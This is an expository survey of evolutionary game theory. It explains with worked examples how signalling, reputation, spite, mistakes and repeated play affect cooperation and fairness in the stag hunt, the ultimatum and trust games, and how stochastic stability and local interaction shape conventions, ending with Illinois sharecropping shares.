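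This "secret handshake" works only if few hare hunters already use the signal. If a share *h* of the population uses the handshake and a share *k* raises a hand but always hunts hare, handshakers earn 3 + *h* − 3*k*. They do better than hare hunters only if they outnumber the false hand-raisers by more than three to one. This is the original three-quarters threshold, applied only to people who raise a hand. According to Skyrms, Zollman showed that the handshake works especially well on a grid, because the signal only has to be unused in the immediate neighbourhood. The handshake can then bring together the first block of stag hunters, and imitation can spread stag hunting from there.

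Skyrms, in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, studied the case where no signal is reserved in this way. Each strategy specifies which of two signals to send, say red or green, and how to respond to each, which makes eight strategies. The population starts with a random mix of all eight. Skyrms reports that signals greatly enlarge the basin of attraction of stag hunting, even though they have no meaning at the start.

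One reason is that players can treat red senders and green senders differently. Stag hunting may be too rare in the population as a whole to spread, but common when two red senders meet. If more than three-quarters of red senders hunt stag with each other, the remaining red senders do better by joining them, and red senders can then earn more than everyone else. More signals create more chances for this to happen.

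Once everyone hunts stag whatever the signal, the signals no longer help anyone predict what a partner will do. They carried information only while the population was changing, but this still affected the final outcome. Someone who studied only the final population would see uninformative signals and might conclude that they had never mattered. Cooperation also survives if everyone later stops using the signals, just as it survives when they can no longer choose their partners.

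Sometimes the signals remain informative. Suppose half the population sends red and half sends green, and players hunt stag only with partners who send the other colour. Partners with different colours earn 4 each, and partners with the same colour earn 3 each. Players who send the rarer colour earn more on average, so the population stays evenly divided. The average payoff is 3.5, between the 3 from everyone hunting hare and the 4 from everyone hunting stag.

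### Talking before dividing the cake

Skyrms also added three signals to the demand game with modest, fair and greedy players. A strategy consists of a signal to send and a demand to make in response to each signal, which gives 81 strategies. As in the stag hunt, signals made the good outcome, equal division, much more likely.

A signal can act as a secret handshake that lets fair players invade the modest–greedy polymorphism. Everyone in that polymorphism earns 1/3, and fair newcomers without signals earn only 1/4. Suppose instead that newcomers send an unused signal, demand half from one another and demand a third from everyone else. As long as the natives ignore the signal, the newcomers earn 1/3 with natives and 1/2 with each other, so they spread from any starting share. Fair newcomers without signals needed correlated encounters to invade, but those with signals can invade even when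 encounters are random, because they adjust their demands to the partner they meet.

### When a sender gains by misleading

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheat who gives the signal cooperators use to recognize each other and then defects earns more from them than they earn from each other. Cooperators can switch to another signal until cheats learn to fake that one too. Skyrms reports that a small population with six signals can cooperate most of the time, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game without signals. This depends on new signals appearing faster than cheats learn to fake the old ones.

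Milder conflicts also tempt people to mislead. In one of Huttegger and colleagues' examples, the receiver wants to choose "high" only when the state is high, which happens 40% of the time, while the sender always wants the receiver to choose it. These are their average payoffs:

| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver ignores signals and chooses "low" | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sender is honest and receiver trusts | 0.88 | 1.00 |
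| Sender always signals "high" and receiver trusts | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Honesty is not an equilibrium, since a trusted sender gains by lying and a deceived receiver gains by ignoring the signals. But a small population in which individuals rarely experimented spent 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. A sender gains 0.40 by moving from silence to honesty but only 0.12 by moving from honesty to lying, so the first change takes hold more easily. This advantage shrinks as the population grows, and communication disappears under the replicator dynamics for large populations.

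When the players' interests are completely opposed, there is no equilibrium with communication. But under the replicator dynamics, the populations can keep changing chaotically instead of reaching an equilibrium, and their signals then carry varying amounts of information.

Signals can also be kept honest by making them hard to fake. *Cheap Talk*, a chapter in Skyrms's book on the stag hunt, notes that the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi each proposed this. A Harvard degree in classics may be irrelevant to a job but still show intelligence and enterprise, and an antelope's high leap may show a predator that the antelope can escape. Signals can be completely honest if faking them does the sender more harm than good.

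At lower costs, signalling may be partly honest. Suppose a quarter of job applicants are able, employers want to hire only them, and a job is worth 1 to any applicant. A certificate costs able applicants 0.1 and others 0.5. In equilibrium, all the able applicants and a third of the others get a certificate, and employers hire half of those who have one. An applicant without ability pays 0.5 for a half chance of a job, so does equally well with or without a certificate. Half of the certificate holders are able, so employers have no reason to hire more or fewer of them.

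Applicants with the certificate have a 50% chance of being able, compared with 25% for applicants overall. Employers don't benefit, because they are right about three-quarters of applicants, the same as if they hired nobody. Able applicants do benefit, with an average payoff of 0.4 after paying for the certificate.

These partly honest equilibria may be more important than fully honest ones. Huttegger and colleagues report simulations in which partly honest equilibria had a sizeable basin of attraction, while fully honest signalling had a surprisingly small one. Partly honest equilibria also remain stable when players occasionally experiment. They may fit the evidence better too, because experiments and field studies usually find signalling costs too low to keep signals fully honest. But in Spence's game, a population that doesn't signal at all is also always stable, so low costs alone do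 not guarantee even partial honesty.

Partial honesty also makes it harder to say what a false signal is. An impostor's certificate gives an employer the same information as a genuine one, since either raises the probability that the holder is able to 50%. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao argue that people who discuss these models rely on a richer idea of content than information alone, especially when they call a signal false. They propose a measure of "functional content" to make that idea precise.

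## Why would anyone trust a stranger or reject an unfair offer?

In the demand game, two people make their claims at the same time, but in the ultimatum game, a proposer moves first by offering a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Game theorists predict what selfish players will do by reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, because refusing it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer the smallest amount possible. The game has other Nash equilibria. If a responder would refuse anything below 40%, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40%, and the responder loses nothing by being prepared to refuse lower offers. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that a selfish responder has no reason to carry out.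 Game theorists call an equilibrium without such threats subgame-perfect, and here it is the one with the smallest offer.

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, summarise experiments from several countries in which most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the sum and about half of responders refuse offers below 30%. Responders who cared only about their own payoff would accept any positive offer.

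The trust game raises a similar puzzle. A trustor can keep some money or invest it with a trustee. The investment grows, and the trustee decides how much of the proceeds to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who foresees this invests nothing, although both could have gained. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that trustors in experiments invest about 50% of their money on average, and trustees return about 37% of the proceeds. If investments triple, a trustor makes a small profit, getting back about 1.1 units for each unit invested.

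### Why refusing can cost almost nothing

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) explains refusals with a two-offer version of the ultimatum game. The table gives the proposer's payoff, then the responder's.

| | Responder accepts low offers | Responder refuses low offers |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Proposers and responders form separate large populations. If x is the share of proposers who make high offers and y is the share of responders who accept low ones, the replicator equations are:

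- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

High offers spread when more than a third of responders refuse low ones. While some proposers still make low offers, responders who refuse them become less common relative to those who accept, but this happens more slowly when low offers are rarer. If only one proposer in a hundred makes a low offer, refusing it reduces a responder's average payoff by 0.01 per game, out of about 2. Once low offers disappear, both kinds of responder earn the same, and the population stops changing.

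Dividing one equation by the other shows that x stays proportional to y²(1 − y) as the populations change. Suppose half of proposers start with high offers and 70% of responders refuse low ones. The share who refuse falls to about 50%, but by then every proposer makes high offers. If only half of responders had refused at the start, low offers would have taken over. If every starting mix is equally likely, the probability of ending with high offers is exactly one-third.

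These states are fragile, however. If a few proposers keep making low offers by mistake, responders who accept them do slightly better than those who refuse. The share who accept slowly rises, and once it passes two-thirds, low offers earn proposers more than high ones. Responders also make mistakes, and Gale and colleagues assume that a mistaken player is equally likely to choose either option. These mistakes pull the share who accept towards one half, which is low enough to make high offers the better choice.

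The outcome depends on which population makes more mistakes. When nearly all offers are high, the two pressures on responders balance if

responders' rate ÷ proposers' rate = y(1 − y) ÷ ((2 − 3y)(2y − 1))

For y between one-half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. High offers can therefore last only if responders make mistakes more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. If responders make mistakes ten times as often, the population can settle with almost all offers high and about 53% of responders willing to accept low ones. Only the ratio of the two mistake rates matters, so the result holds even if mistakes are extremely rare.

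Gale and colleagues expect responders to be more careless than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. A responder who rejects a tiny offer loses almost nothing, while the proposer can lose nearly the whole sum.

They also simulated a fuller game with 40 units to divide, in which each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. All offers and minimums were equally common at the start. These are the offers that proposers settled on when 1% of them were subject to mistakes:

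| Responders subject to mistakes | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

When mistakes became rarer as the stakes rose, the final offer was 9 in all sixteen versions they tried. They warn against taking this figure, just over 20%, seriously because it depends on which mistakes people make. If responders' mistakes are mostly very low minimums, the final offer falls. Changing the payoffs can also change the result. If a proposer in the two-offer game got 5 instead of 3 from an accepted low offer, evenly split responders would no longer deter low offers, and high offers would disappear whatever the ratio of mistakes.

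The same reasoning may explain why people behave more selfishly in a related experiment, the best-shot game. The first player can pay for something that benefits both, or leave the second player to pay. In a simplified version, the first player gets 0.4 by paying, 3.7 if the second player pays and nothing if neither does. Paying first is worthwhile only if at least 89% of second players would refuse to pay. In the two-offer ultimatum game, by comparison, the higher offer is worthwhile if a third of responders would refuse the lower one. In the laboratory, best-shot players come close to the subgame-perfect outcome.

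### Can mistakes alone produce fair offers?

Mistakes may also affect offers by making responders unpredictable. If responders' minimum acceptable offers are spread evenly between nothing and the whole sum, an offer of a share p is accepted with probability p and leaves the proposer 1 − p, so the proposer's average payoff is p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one-half, so even a proposer who doesn't care about fairness does best by offering half. Proposers also have more to lose from a mistake. If ten euros are at stake, a responder who refuses one euro loses one, but a proposer who offers one when two would have been accepted loses the eight they would have kept.

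*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) studies these effects in small populations under weak selection, where success only slightly raises a strategy's chance of spreading. In the main simulations, each of 100 players plays everyone else in both roles, and some newcomers adopt a random offer and a random minimum acceptable offer. Weaker selection leads to higher offers and minimums. The paper also reports an experiment in which people made higher offers when others behaved inconsistently, which fits the argument about unpredictable responders. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) also finds that weak selection generally favours fair strategies when proposers and responders evolve separately.

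Akdeniz and van Veelen (*Evolution and the ultimatum game*, 2021) object that much of this apparent fairness comes from the way the models introduce new strategies. The minimum offer a newcomer will accept is drawn at random between 0% and 100%, so it averages 50%. Since selection pushes minimums towards zero, newcomers usually have higher minimums than the rest of the population and pull the average up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let newcomers differ from their parents by at most ten percentage points, average offers and minimums fell considerably. They found the same problem in the model by Gale and colleagues.

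Offers in the model can still approach the levels seen in experiments if selection is weak enough, but this is poor evidence for the model. Without selection, the average offer drifts to 50% because that is the middle of the range, so a modeller can get almost any average between zero and one-half by choosing the strength of selection.

The rest of the evidence fits the model less well. Under very weak selection, almost everyone in a simulated population makes the same offer at any given time, but that offer drifts across the whole range over the generations. Offers are also almost unrelated to the minimums that responders will accept. In experiments, people differ far more within groups and far less between groups than in the simulations, and offers reflect what responders in the group will accept.

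Akdeniz and van Veelen also compare the predicted distribution of minimum acceptable offers with laboratory data. If refusing brings no benefit and survives only because of mistakes, the most common minimum should be zero, and higher minimums should be progressively rarer. The data do not show this pattern. Mistakes may help a norm of refusing survive, but refusing seems also to have brought some advantage.

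### A reputation for refusing

One possible advantage is that people who refuse low offers get better ones later. Nowak and colleagues model this with players who take both roles equally often and divide a sum of 1. An offer is either high (h) or low (l), with both below one-half. Three strategies matter most:

- Selfish players offer l and accept anything.
- Fair players offer h and refuse l.
- Soft players offer h but accept anything.

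Without information about past behaviour, selfish players eventually take over. Soft players earn as much as fair ones while everyone offers h, so their share can rise by chance. Once soft players are common enough, low offers become profitable.

Now suppose that accepted offers sometimes become known, and that players who usually offer h take advantage of this. They reduce their offers to anyone who accepts low offers, by an average of a. A soft player in a fair population then earns 1 − a instead of 1, so even a small reduction means that soft players can no longer drift in. In a population of only fair and selfish players, fairness spreads if the share of fair players exceeds h − a. If h is 40% of the sum and a is 10%, the threshold is 30%.

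In a simulation with 100 players and a full range of offers, each player made about 50 offers per generation and received about as many. Proposers offered their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted before, whichever was smaller. They occasionally tried a slightly lower offer. When nobody learned about past deals, offers fell close to zero. As more players learned about each deal, offers and the minimum amounts players would accept rose towards one-half, without the same two players having to meet again.

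The fair outcome depends on a rule that Nowak and colleagues impose, which excludes players who demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Without this rule, perfect information would shift the advantage from proposers to responders. Responders could commit to refusing anything less than nearly the whole sum, and proposers would have to give in. Reputation gives responders bargaining power, but it does not by itself explain why they demand no more than half.

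### Refusing out of spite

A fourth strategy in this model is to offer l and refuse l. Players who use it make the same low offers that they refuse from others, so they can hardly be upholding a norm of fairness. A player who refuses a low offer loses l, and the proposer loses 1 − l. Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms others and also harms, or at least does not directly benefit, the individual who does it.

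Spite can be an advantage in a very small group, because harming a competitor improves one's relative position. In a group of N players who are otherwise selfish, a single spiteful player earns 1 − l per pair of games, one game in each role. The others earn 1 with each other but only l with the spiteful player. On average, the spiteful player does better than the others only if l is less than 1/N. In a group of ten, spite helps only against offers below 10%, and in a group of a hundred, only against offers below 1%.

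Patrick Forber and Rory Smead, in *The Evolution of Fairness through Spite* (2014), show that spite can also evolve in larger populations if players meet their own type less often than chance (anti-correlation), because spiteful players then direct more of their harm at players with other strategies. For example, suppose half the population is spiteful, half is selfish, and a low offer is 10% of the sum. Spiteful players do better than selfish ones if everyone is at least about 11% less likely than chance to meet their own type.

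Spite can encourage fair offers because it makes low ones risky. If high offers are 40% and low ones 10%, proposers earn more from high offers once more than a third of responders refuse low ones, whatever their reasons for refusing. Forber and Smead find that anti-correlation makes fair play more likely to evolve, but that spite evolves along with it. In divide-the-cake, anti-correlation had mostly harmed fairness because it helped greedy players avoid one another.

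### Bargaining with the same person again

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a responder who refuses a low offer may get a better one next time. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, model this with fixed roles and two possible offers, high and low. In each round, the responder decides whether to insist on a high offer without seeing that round's offer. Players can always choose high, always choose low, or react to what the other did in the previous round. Compliant players start high and then copy their partner's last choice.

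Longer relationships do not always favor high offers. Suppose all responders are compliant. A compliant proposer makes the high offer, h, every time and keeps 1 − h. A stubborn proposer always makes the low offer, l. The responder rejects it in the first round but then gives in, so the proposer gets nothing at first and 1 − l in every later round. If the chance of another round is d, the stubborn proposer averages d(1 − l) per round, so compliant proposers do better only if d is less than (1 − h)/(1 − l). If a high offer is half the money and a low one is 5%, this limit is about 0.53, which corresponds to an average of 2.1 rounds.

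Responders who always insist on a high offer do better at protecting fairness, because a stubborn proposer gets nothing from them. These responders and compliant proposers can keep out pairs who always choose low, however long the relationship. But compliant responders earn just as much while offers are high, so they can drift in, as soft players did in the model without reputation. Stubborn proposers can then exploit them if relationships are long. When Mandal and colleagues simulated finite populations under strong selection, fairness became less common as populations grew and as relationships lengthened.

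Learning can give a different result when players consider future rewards. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a player estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies two such learners in an ultimatum game with offers of 30%, 50% and 80%. Each learner sees what both did in the previous round. When they care only about their own payoffs, the proposer offers half about 85% of the time and the responder insists on half about as often.

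These learners revise their estimates slowly and give considerable weight to future rewards, and Zheng and colleagues report that fairness depends on both. A responder must be willing to lose money now to get better offers later, and remember the benefits of having done so. The simulations run for up to 100 million rounds with the same two players, so they show how fairness could develop within a relationship but give much less support to the idea that strangers would learn it in a few meetings.

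Zhang and colleagues then gave both learners an extra reward whenever their payoffs were equal. With a moderate weight on this reward, proposers almost always offered half, but responders became more willing to accept 30%. Responders lost little by accepting low offers, because such offers had become rare, and accepting ensured a deal when one did occur. People who accept a low offer in such a population may therefore care about fairness as much as those who refuse it.

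### Why trust is harder to sustain

In the ultimatum game, responders who refuse low offers give up less money as their refusals deter such offers. In the trust game, however, trustworthy trustees give up more as trust spreads, because they return some money each time someone invests.

Suppose a trustor has 1 unit and can either keep it or invest it. An investment grows to 3, and the trustee either returns half or keeps everything. Trusting pays when more than two-thirds of trustees are trustworthy, since a trustor then averages more than 1. But a trustworthy trustee earns 1.5 from each investment, while one who betrays the trustor earns 3. If x is the share of trustors who invest and y is the share of trustees who return half, the replicator equations are:

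- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.5y − 1)
- dy/dt = −1.5xy(1 − y)

Trustworthiness declines whenever anyone invests. If half of trustors invest at first and 90% of trustees are trustworthy, for example, trust spreads until about 59% of trustors invest. By then only two-thirds of trustees are trustworthy, so trust starts to fall and eventually vanishes. About 11% of trustees are still trustworthy at the end, because once nobody invests, being trustworthy doesn't lower their payoff.

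Reputation can prevent this collapse if it is reliable enough. Suppose trustors learn about a trustee's past betrayals with probability k, refuse to invest with known betrayers, and invest with everyone else. A trustee who always betrays then earns 3(1 − k) on average, while a trustworthy one still earns 1.5, so being trustworthy earns more only if k is above one-half. More generally, the chance of being found out has to exceed the share of the proceeds that trustworthy trustees return.

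This protection can weaken when almost every trustee is trustworthy, because trustors who never check then do as well as those who do, and better if checking takes any effort. As fewer people check, k can fall below one-half, and betrayal becomes profitable again. A public record that everyone sees without effort avoids this problem, as long as betrayers can't start again under a new name.

Repeated dealings can replace public information. Suppose a trustor keeps investing until the trustee betrays them, and each round is followed by another with probability d. A trustworthy trustee earns an average of 1.5/(1 − d) in total, while one who betrays immediately earns 3. Honesty earns more if d is above one-half. But if both players know which round is last, the trustee has no reason to be honest in that round. The trustor therefore won't invest in it, which removes the reason for honesty in the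 round before, and so on back to the start. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced players trusted much less when the number of rounds was fixed than when the game could always continue.

In another model, Q-learners take turns as trustor and trustee. Trust and trustworthiness become common when the learners retain past experience and weight future rewards heavily, the same conditions under which fairness became common in the ultimatum game. Taking turns helps because a trustee who betrays their partner will soon need that partner's trust, an incentive that strangers who meet only once don't have.

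### Can a dislike of inequality evolve?

People may refuse a low offer because they dislike the result, rather than because they have calculated what a reputation is worth. The indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, models how such preferences evolve. People act on their preferences, and the preferences that bring them higher material payoffs spread.

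Torsell models dislike of inequality by subtracting α times the gap between the two shares from a person's own share. In the ultimatum game, a responder with this preference rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α) of the money. The smallest acceptable offer is one-sixth if the dislike is mild (α = 0.25) and one-third if it is strong (α = 1).

If the game is anonymous and people play it only once, a preference for rejecting unfair offers can only lose its owner money. Güth and Yaari's fair-minded responders do well because proposers can see that they will refuse low offers, and so offer them more. In *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023), fair-minded players do better for a different reason. Players bargain over a sum of unknown size, and selfish players ask for too much and often get nothing. But this advantage disappears if players are even slightly unsure what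 kind of person they are playing against.

In Torsell's repeated demand game, inequality-averse players do better than selfish ones, even though players cannot see each other's preferences. A player's aversion to inequality changes what a partner learns to demand, much as a reputation would. Two players who both strongly dislike inequality divide the money equally from the first round and waste none of it.

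The advantage is usually large enough to outweigh chance. Torsell simulated 1,000 populations of 200 people, each with a random mix of selfish and inequality-averse members. The inequality-averse took over in 990 of them. Even when they started with 20 people or fewer, they took over in 77 of 87 populations.

Torsell doesn't conclude that evolution generally favours a dislike of inequality. The simulated people play only one kind of game, and the only alternative preference is pure selfishness. The same dislike could be a handicap in other games. In the dictator game, for example, one person divides the money and the other has no say, so sharing costs the divider money and brings no material benefit. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, study people who play both ultimatum and dictator games and can't adjust their preferences to the game. A strong preference for reciprocity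 evolves, but little concern for equality as such.

Gale and colleagues suggest starting from habits rather than preferences. People may learn these habits in everyday bargaining, where refusing a bad deal can protect a reputation or leave time to find a better one, and then bring them into the laboratory. On this view, anger at a low offer is part of the habit, and people appeal to fairness afterwards to explain it. Gale and colleagues support this with an earlier experiment in which Binmore and others used early rounds of the demand game to steer randomly chosen groups towards different divisions. When the experimenters later asked what would be fair, the typical answer in each group was close to the division it had settled on.

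## How far does history decide which convention a population gets?

A population's history can affect which convention it gets only if more than one convention is stable, as with driving on the left or the right. Even then, the starting point may not decide between them. In a model where neighbours on a grid divided ten dimes, for example, unequal outcomes were possible, but the starting point hardly ever made a difference.

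A stronger claim is that a small accident can lock in a convention if it happens early enough. If 51% of drivers keep left, the replicator dynamics lead everyone to keep left. But if 2% of all drivers accidentally switch from left to right while the split is still that close, everyone ends up keeping right. Once 69% keep left, the same accident doesn't change the outcome.

Conventions can outlast whatever led people to adopt them. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) notes that railways in New South Wales and Victoria had different gauges, so trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) traces hedge funds' customary 20% performance fee to Alfred Winslow Jones, who started the first hedge fund in the 1940s and claimed that Phoenician merchants had charged the same. Many Americans still retired at 65 in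 the 1990s, although a change in the law in the early 1960s had made retiring at 62 worth about as much.

### Counting the experiments

Under the replicator equation, a population that settles on a convention keeps it forever. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 1990 that this is misleading if small shocks never stop, because eventually enough people will happen to experiment at once to overturn any convention. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed how to work out which convention prevails in the long run. They count how many people would have to experiment at the same time to move the population from each stable state into another's basin of attraction. A state is stochastically stable if the population spends almost all its time there when experiments are very rare. When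 there are two stable states, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more simultaneous experiments to leave.

Suppose ten hunters each hunt with each of the other nine, for the usual payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Each hunter chooses whatever would have paid best against the others' last choices, but occasionally does the opposite. Hunting stag pays better if at least seven of the other nine do it, since seven shared stags are worth 28 and nine hares are worth 27.

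If everyone hunts stag and three people try hare, the other seven each see only six other stag hunters and switch to hare. The three experimenters see seven and go back to stag, but three stag hunters are too few for stag to be worth hunting, so soon everyone hunts hare. To get from hare to stag, eight people have to experiment at once. The table shows roughly how long the population takes, on average, to change in each direction.

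| Chance of experimenting | Wait to leave stag | Wait to leave hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 rounds | 2.7 million rounds |
| 1% | 8,800 rounds | 230 trillion rounds |

Both waits grow as experiments become rarer, but the wait to leave hare grows much faster. In the limit, the group spends all its time hunting hare, even if it started with stag. As Mailath (1997) writes in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, "History does not matter."

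The better convention does not necessarily prevail in the long run. Kandori and colleagues proved that in large populations playing symmetric games with two strategies and two stable conventions, the risk-dominant convention prevails. Stag hunting would be risk-dominant if a hare were worth only 1. Mailath calculated that when a hare is worth 3 and everyone in a party has to cooperate, stag hunting prevails only if each hunter's share of the stag is worth more than 6 in parties of two, 12 in parties of three and 24 in parties of four.

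### Why equal shares win in the long run

The same method gives a more encouraging result for dividing a cake. In the 4–6 polymorphism of the ten-dime game, two-thirds of the population demand four dimes and one-third demand six, and everyone earns an average of four. If a fraction *y* of the population switches from demanding six to demanding five, those who switch get five dimes from people who demand four and from each other, so they earn an average of 5 × (2/3 + *y*). This is more than four once *y* exceeds 2/15. In a population of 10,000, 1,334 people have to switch, the figure Alexander and Skyrms give. Demanding five then earns more than either other demand and spreads to everyone.

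The same kind of change can overturn the other polymorphisms. The table shows how many people out of 10,000 would need to switch from the high demand to five.

| Starting state | Switches that lead to equal shares |
|---|---|
| 4–6 polymorphism | 1,334 |
| 3–7 polymorphism | 1,715 |
| 2–8 polymorphism | 1,501 |
| 1–9 polymorphism | 889 |

Overturning equal division takes at least 2,000 switches, because demanding five dimes earns the most as long as more than 80% of people do it. Those people then earn more than four dimes on average, while anyone who demands less earns at most four and anyone who demands more earns less than two. Leaving equal division therefore takes more switches than reaching it from any of the polymorphisms, which makes it stochastically stable.

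Young had reached this result in a model with two populations, such as landlords and tenants. People choose the best reply to a sample of the other side's recent demands, but occasionally make mistakes. Suppose that by convention landlords get seven units out of ten and tenants get three. If a fraction *q* of the tenants in a landlord's sample demanded four, insisting on seven earns the landlord 7 × (1 − *q*) on average, while settling for six earns six. The landlord settles for six once *q* exceeds 1/7. By the same reasoning, tenants settle for two only if more than a third of the landlords they sample demanded eight.

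A side that gets *x* units gives up one unit when more than 1/*x* of its sample demands it. The side with the larger share therefore gives up a unit more easily, so unequal conventions tend to move towards equality. At an even split of five units each, neither side gives up a unit until more than a fifth of its sample demands it, and no other division is as hard to displace.

This assumes that both sides have samples of the same size. At an even split, someone who sees five demands gives in after two unexpectedly high ones, while someone who sees twenty gives in only after five. The side with more information therefore does better in the long run, and an unequal division can be stochastically stable.

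Young's 2015 review describes an experiment by Gallo that tested this prediction. Groups of six buyers bargained over 17 units with a computerized seller, which usually chose the best reply to a sample of the buyers' demands. Each buyer saw some of the seller's recent demands on neighbouring buyers. In one network every buyer saw eight of these demands, while in another network five of the six buyers saw only two. Buyers demanded about 10% more in the better-informed network.

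In 11 of the 13 trials, nearly all the buyers settled on the same demand, after 33 rounds on average. That demand ranged from 9 to 14 units across these trials. Chance and the network thus allowed a wide range of outcomes within 50 rounds, whatever would have happened in the long run. Because the seller was programmed to follow the model, the experiment tests only how people learn as buyers.

### What if people experiment less when things are going well?

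Counting experiments works only if people experiment about equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this assumption. When everyone hunts stag, they already get the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to try anything else, whereas hare hunters might experiment in the hope of a higher payoff.

Suppose the ten hunters are restless while hare hunting prevails and experiment 10% of the time, but are content while stag hunting prevails and experiment only 0.1% of the time. Leaving hare hunting requires eight of them to experiment at once, which still takes about 2.7 million rounds. Leaving stag hunting requires only three, but this now takes about 8.4 million rounds because experiments are so rare. The group therefore spends roughly three-quarters of its time hunting stag.

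The result changes in the limit only if the two rates shrink at different speeds. If stag hunters always experimented half as often as hare hunters, hare would still win as both rates approached zero. But if the stag hunters' rate were the cube of the hare hunters' rate, stag would win. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, with suitably chosen experiment rates, the long-run outcome can come arbitrarily close to any that was possible without experiments. This includes any strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone.

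The theorem does not make all rates equally plausible. A common alternative assumption is that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, and in two-strategy coordination games one standard version also selects the risk-dominant convention. But a claim that a norm wins in the long run needs evidence about why people depart from norms and how often they depart from each one.

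### How long is the long run?

Even if equal division is stochastically stable, a population may not reach it in a realistic amount of time. Alexander and Skyrms ask how long it would take for 1,334 people in a population of 10,000 to try demanding five at once.

Suppose 1% of people experiment in each generation and choose among the eleven possible demands at random. About nine people per generation then try demanding five. They earn 3.3 dimes on average while everyone else earns four, so under the discrete replicator rule their number falls by about a sixth per generation. New experimenters replace those who give up, which keeps the number demanding five at around 55. Displacing the 4–6 polymorphism would take more than 1,334, and a chance rise to that level is so unlikely that the polymorphism is effectively permanent.

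A small group can change its convention more easily. In a village of 30 people, five switches would be enough. In a larger population, more people have to experiment together, so history matters for longer.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, shows that this changes when people interact with only a few neighbours. On a circle of hunters who choose the best reply, hare hunting spreads from any two neighbours who try it at the same time. With 10,000 stag hunters, 1% of whom experiment in each round, one such pair appears per round on average, so hare hunting takes over within a few hundred rounds. If everyone hunted with everyone else, about 2,500 people would have to try hare at once for it to take over, and typically only about 100 do.

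Local interaction speeds up good changes as well as bad ones. If a hare were worth 1, patches of stag hunters would spread around the circle just as quickly. On the bargaining grid, a small clump of people who demand half can have the same effect as the 1,334. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, find that a better practice spreads slowly through well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly through poorly connected ones where links are mostly local.

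When no convention is better than another, however, local interaction can preserve differences. In an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, pairs of people tried to give a face the same name. In one group that Young shows, everyone could meet everyone else, and a single name had displaced all the others by round 24. In a group arranged in a ring, people met only their four nearest neighbours, and by round 10 five names had each taken over a different stretch of the ring.

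People can also agree to change together rather than wait for enough independent accidents. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China, partly because parents feared that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband. Official bans failed. Reformers then organized societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and the practice almost disappeared within a generation. Young takes this account from the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who argues that the pledges changed many families' expectations at once. Calculations that treat every experiment as independent can therefore greatly overestimate how long a bad convention will last.

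### Sharing the harvest

Farming contracts offer some of the best field evidence on how conventions of division vary. In a sharecropping contract, the tenant pays the landowner a fixed share of the crop instead of a money rent. If the two sides bargained only over what each farm was worth, the shares should vary with land quality.

Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined 935 sharecropping contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. Northern Illinois is flatter and on average more fertile than the south. The table shows how often tenants received each of the three usual shares.

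| Tenant's share | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

A larger share helps compensate tenants for poorer soil, so the difference between the regions makes economic sense, but the uniformity within each region is harder to explain. The best farms in a single county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst. Yet almost every tenant in Tazewell County, in the north, gets half the crop, so a tenant on the best land can receive nearly twice as much per acre as one on the worst. Most southern tenants get a larger share than northern tenants with soil of the same quality.

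Young and Burke consider several explanations that don't involve custom. Average wages are lower in the south, so competition from other jobs doesn't seem to explain why landowners there offer tenants more. Output on better land is no higher than the soil alone would predict, which is evidence against the idea that better tenants move there. Other contract terms could make up for the uniform shares, and southern tenants do pay for some of their larger share. Nearly all tenants who get three-fifths or two-thirds of the corn also buy all the seed, while those who get half usually split the cost. But inputs also follow a few standard arrangements, and the differences in contract terms still show up in tenants' net incomes.

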